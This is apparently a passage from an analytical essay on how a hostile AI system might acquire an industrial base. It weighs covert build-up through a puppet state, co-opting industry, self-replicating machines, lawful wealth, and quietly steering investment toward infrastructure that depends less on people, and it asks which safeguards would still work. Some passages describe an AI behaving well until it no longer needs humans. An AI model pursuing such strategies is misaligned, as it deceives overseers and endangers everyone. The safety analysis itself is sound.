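A large independent base would be hard to hide. Turchin thinks other countries would see an ordinary robotic build-up and attack before it was finished. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes how governments could watch for new chip plants, inspect existing ones, and use satellite images and electricity records to check that a plant had shut down. Such monitoring is practical because few places make advanced chips. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), monitoring would become much harder if someone learned to make AI chips without today's enormous fabs, but new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

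Turchin describes how an AI system might avoid an early attack. It would take over one country through a human puppet, build robots and factories there, and then use biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones against everyone else. He thinks construction might take about a year, with chip plants the hardest part. He also thinks the industrial base would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy.

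A year looks far too short, since even TSMC needs three to five years to bring a fab to full output. Even if the captured country were the United States, with about $55 trillion of business and public assets, matching the world's $290 trillion of produced capital would take 2.4 doublings, or nearly two and a half years at Davidson and Hadshar's pace of one doubling a year. Construction on that scale would be almost impossible to hide. Turchin's scenario also begins by capturing a country with all its industry, so it supports the conclusion that takeovers run through the existing economy.

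People would have to want to stop the new factories, not just notice them. Terafab is widely known, and ASML has sped up its deliveries. A fab that will eventually serve a hostile AI system looks the same as one that will serve its shareholders, especially if the AI system hasn't shown hostility.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will hand over important systems willingly and then find it too painful to take them back. It gives the example of a hospital where AI raises the number of lives saved each week from 100 to 200. Removing the AI would restore a standard that everyone had recently accepted, but 100 more people would die each week.

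The essay also cites the response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931. American officials considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour, but critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives. The country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. The essay acknowledges that a tribute is a much weaker reason for cutting the power than a threat to everyone's life. But people would have to agree that the threat was real, and the company selling the AI, its customers and some experts would probably deny it.

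The claim that people would stop an AI system from acquiring an industrial base is therefore plausible only if the base has no convincing ordinary purpose.

### Is capture really cheaper?

Co-opting existing industry through orders, management or influence is cheap. But buying TSMC would cost several times as much as copying its plant, and seizing it might leave the AI system with fabs that don't work. So the fourth premise is true for co-option, mostly false for buying chip companies, and doubtful for seizing them.

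AI Impacts doubts that even co-option would be easy, because an AI system that needed the whole supply chain would have to win over workers in many countries, which is much harder than persuading a few carefully chosen people. That would be a serious difficulty if the workers had to knowingly take the system's side, but most of them would only have to keep doing their jobs for their usual pay.

But their employers and governments might refuse, as Huawei found when it lost TSMC as a supplier. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that market shares can understate a supplier's power to refuse, because a firm with a small share may make something that nobody else can replace quickly.

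Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect a powerful AI system to start with existing industry. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that it would use humanity's computers, industrial machines and laboratories until it could build something better. They argue that early humans started with no tools and still built an industrial civilisation, so a far cleverer system that started with our factories should find it easier.

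Humans took many thousands of years to do this, so the comparison shows only that it is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to capture human industry because it is already there and convenient, even if the system could manage without it. If they are right, making existing industry harder to capture might only delay the AI system while it found another way.

### Technology that needs very little capital

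Copying today's industry would cost trillions of dollars, but an AI system might invent something cheaper. In one possibility Yudkowsky suggested in 2022, the AI system emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and chemicals from the air. The first batch might cost no more than an ordinary laboratory order.

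Turchin lists several reasons why this would suit a hostile AI system. The machines could multiply quickly, work without people and stay hidden until they attacked. They might also provide better computing than chips, so the AI system would no longer depend on data centres that people could bomb or switch off.

Nobody yet knows how to build such machines. Fodor argues that designing them would take years of experiments, because simulations can't supply all the missing knowledge. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* adds that the experiments would need top laboratories, which people run.

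The forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* defends the idea. Its title refers to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building things atom by atom. The post argues that living things already copy themselves from cheap materials, and that evolution has tried only a small part of what is possible. One commenter replied that the best-known research on building with diamond-like materials had gradually stopped because the materials' surfaces were so hard to work with. The commenter thought engineered biology was more promising, but saw no obvious way for it to make computer chips.

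Cotra hesitates to call this route very unlikely. She can imagine very capable AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory work until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee expects radically new technology to take longer.

Even this route would begin in the existing economy, but it might need only a few laboratories for a few years, which an AI system could rent without controlling any existing industry. Epoch AI proposes making such debates more precise by specifying the technology and the abilities of the AI workers, then estimating the time and resources they would need. Without a good estimate of this kind, there is little basis for treating this route as either likely or negligible.

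### Growing rich within the law

An AI system could also get factories by earning money and buying them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They think this would make a violent takeover less likely.

Their reasoning starts with what each side could expect from a war. Suppose that war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 0.5 × 80% = 40%, so both would do better to agree on any split that gives each of them more than that. In general, attacking is worthwhile for the AI system if

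p × (1 − d) > s

where p is its chance of winning, d is the share of resources that war destroys, and s is the share it would have in peace. If p rises to 95% and d falls to 5%, the left side is about 90%, and people would have to give up nearly everything to make peace more attractive.

Trade makes peace more likely by increasing total output. If trading with people produced twice as much as the AI system could produce alone, half of that output would be worth more to the system than 90% of what it could produce alone.

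Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to trade even if AI systems were better at every job. Suppose an AI system can use an hour of computing either to produce $500 of research or to operate robots that service ten servers. A person would take ten hours to service them and charges $30 an hour. The AI system does better to hire the person for $300 and use the hour of computing for research. If the research becomes more valuable, the AI system gains even more by hiring people.

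This trade works only while computing is scarce. If the AI system builds so many chips that another hour of computing is worth only $100, it is better off servicing its own servers, even if people would do the work for $20 an hour. Trade could also fail if the AI system's main shortage were something people need to survive, such as energy. An expanding industrial base would therefore gradually remove one reason to keep the peace.

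Salib and Goldstein recognise that property rights could make matters worse if they allowed an AI system that still needed people to become one that could easily defeat people and gained nothing from trading with them. They would pair the rights with duties. For example, AI systems would be banned from buying weapons or political influence and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. Fines would depend on how much closer a violation brought the AI system to being uncontrollable, since the violation might do no immediate harm.

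An AI system could gather enormous wealth openly and lawfully. Suppliers would be glad to sell to it and the government would collect taxes from it, so people might not start to object until it owned enough to ignore them.

### Starting from a very small seed

Carl Feynman, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes starting with something much smaller than any chip plant. His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre across, weighing 50 kilograms and containing robot arms and miniature machine tools. Software in a distant data centre would control it. Given steel, electronics and a few other parts, it would make useful objects for sale or build another Autofac.

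Feynman estimates that a skilled machinist would need about a year to make all the machines in a machine shop. An Autofac's tools are a fifth of the normal size, which makes them five times faster. It can work about four times as many hours as a person, but he assumes it is half as efficient because it is clumsy:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

At that rate, one Autofac could become a thousand in a year and a billion in three. A commenter on the post about Drexler guesses that a machine shop would need about five years to copy most of its own equipment. With the same adjustments, the doubling time would be six months, and growing from one machine to a billion would take 15 years.

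Earlier designs were mostly slower and heavier. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, includes a NASA proposal from the early 1980s for a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would copy itself in a year. According to the survey, copying time in such proposals tends to rise with the fourth root of the machine's mass. By that pattern, a 50-kilogram version of the NASA factory would copy itself in about eight weeks, which makes Feynman's five weeks look less outlandish. But these are mostly designs on paper, so the pattern may only show that engineers make similar guesses.

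The Autofac can't make its own electronics, so even with supplies of steel and electricity, each copy would need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, containing chips and other parts that the machines couldn't make. A billion packs at $1,000 each would cost $1 trillion, about the same as the low estimate for a minimum base. The machines would also use 3 kilowatts each, or 3,000 gigawatts in total, which is nearly as much electricity as the world now uses. Feynman proposes that the machines build windmills to supply this power.

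A small seed could therefore produce a huge amount of metalwork, but it would depend on human chipmakers until it had copied the chip industry too. It also could not easily escape human attention by moving somewhere remote. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) estimates that a machine-run industrial base in space might take several decades to a century to build. The base would rely less on Earth as it made more of its own parts, so people could most easily stop it during its first decades.

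### Letting people build it

The easiest way for an AI system to get an independent industrial base might be to help people build one. A comment on *If Drexler Is Wrong* describes how an AI system that needed a complete robotic supply chain would behave extremely well and explain to investors and governments how much they could gain from robot factories. People would find out whether its good behaviour was genuine only once the factories could run without them.

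Some of this would happen without scheming. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI systems will design robots and manage the people who build them, because automating manual work would be so profitable. Karnofsky also expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful.

Under these conditions, building a base is hard to distinguish from capturing one. TrendForce forecasts that the nine large cloud companies will spend about $2.5 trillion in 2026 and 2027, which is within the range for a minimum base. If the world's stock of AI computing keeps tripling every year, eight-ninths of the stock in two years will be equipment nobody has installed yet. An AI system that gained control of the industry then would mostly be capturing things that don't exist today, and might have helped design them.

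It could do that without stealing anything. Suppose a cloud company asks an AI system to choose between two plans for $100 billion of data centres. One should earn 12% a year, while the other should earn 11.5% but has its own power stations and repair robots. The AI system recommends the second and truthfully says that it is more reliable. The owners give up $500 million a year, and the AI system gets data centres that depend less on people.

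How much of an independent base people would pay for depends on how much of it is profitable to build. It is doubtful whether automating the small upstream jobs that Collier raised in Cotra and Lee's debate would be profitable. If general-purpose robots become cheap enough to do those jobs too, people may pay for the entire base. Otherwise, the AI system will eventually have to propose projects that make little commercial sense, which should be easier to question.

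In the first case, the cost gap would not protect anyone. Even if an independent base cost $50 trillion, the AI system would pay none of it, because human owners expecting a profit would have paid for every part.

### Who could still refuse?

An optimist can take some comfort from the number of people and companies an AI system would depend on along the way. Suppose it needs ten suppliers, none of them replaceable, and each has a 10% chance of becoming suspicious and refusing to help. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

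1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

and with thirty suppliers it is 96%. Salib and Goldstein add that people wouldn't need a perfect way of stopping an AI system to make an attack unattractive. An emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips might hurt the AI system badly while leaving most ordinary computing alone.

But suppliers might not decide independently. They would see the same reassuring evidence, want the same profits and perhaps take advice from the same AI system. If they all made the same decision, thirty suppliers would provide no more protection than one, and the chance of refusal would stay at 10%. The pessimist's main reply to the optimist is that many people could refuse, but none of them may see a reason to until refusing would mean large losses.

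*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a legal right to switch the AI off might be of little practical use by then. *The Closing Window* rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but the influence of AI companies as reversible.

On the optimistic view, the most useful safeguards are at the suppliers that any large industrial base depends on, especially chip plants and the firms that equip them. *The Closing Window* describes new chips as much easier to track than chips already sold. Controls on new production could therefore limit how fast a hostile AI system grew, but they would do little against one running undetected on existing chips, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Several suppliers would also need to be able to refuse to sell without going bankrupt, and to judge the evidence without relying on the same AI system.

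If the pessimist is right, safeguards matter most before people hand over the work. People would have to decide which AI systems to trust with investment plans, when to let a plant operate without staff, and how much evidence about a system's goals to demand beforehand. Waiting until a system seized something would be too late, because it might gain control without ever needing to.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. People can make it much easier for AI systems to get into real-world systems by connecting them to factories and power grids.

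Societies sometimes give up things they depend on. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, nuclear power supplied between a quarter and a third of Japan's electricity. By May 2012 every reactor was offline. Japan managed by saving electricity, importing more fuel and running existing gas and oil plants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends similar preparations for AI: independent backup systems, people who still know how to do the work, and practice at switching over. Japan's backup plants were expensive to run, and a company competing on cost would have been tempted to close them years earlier.
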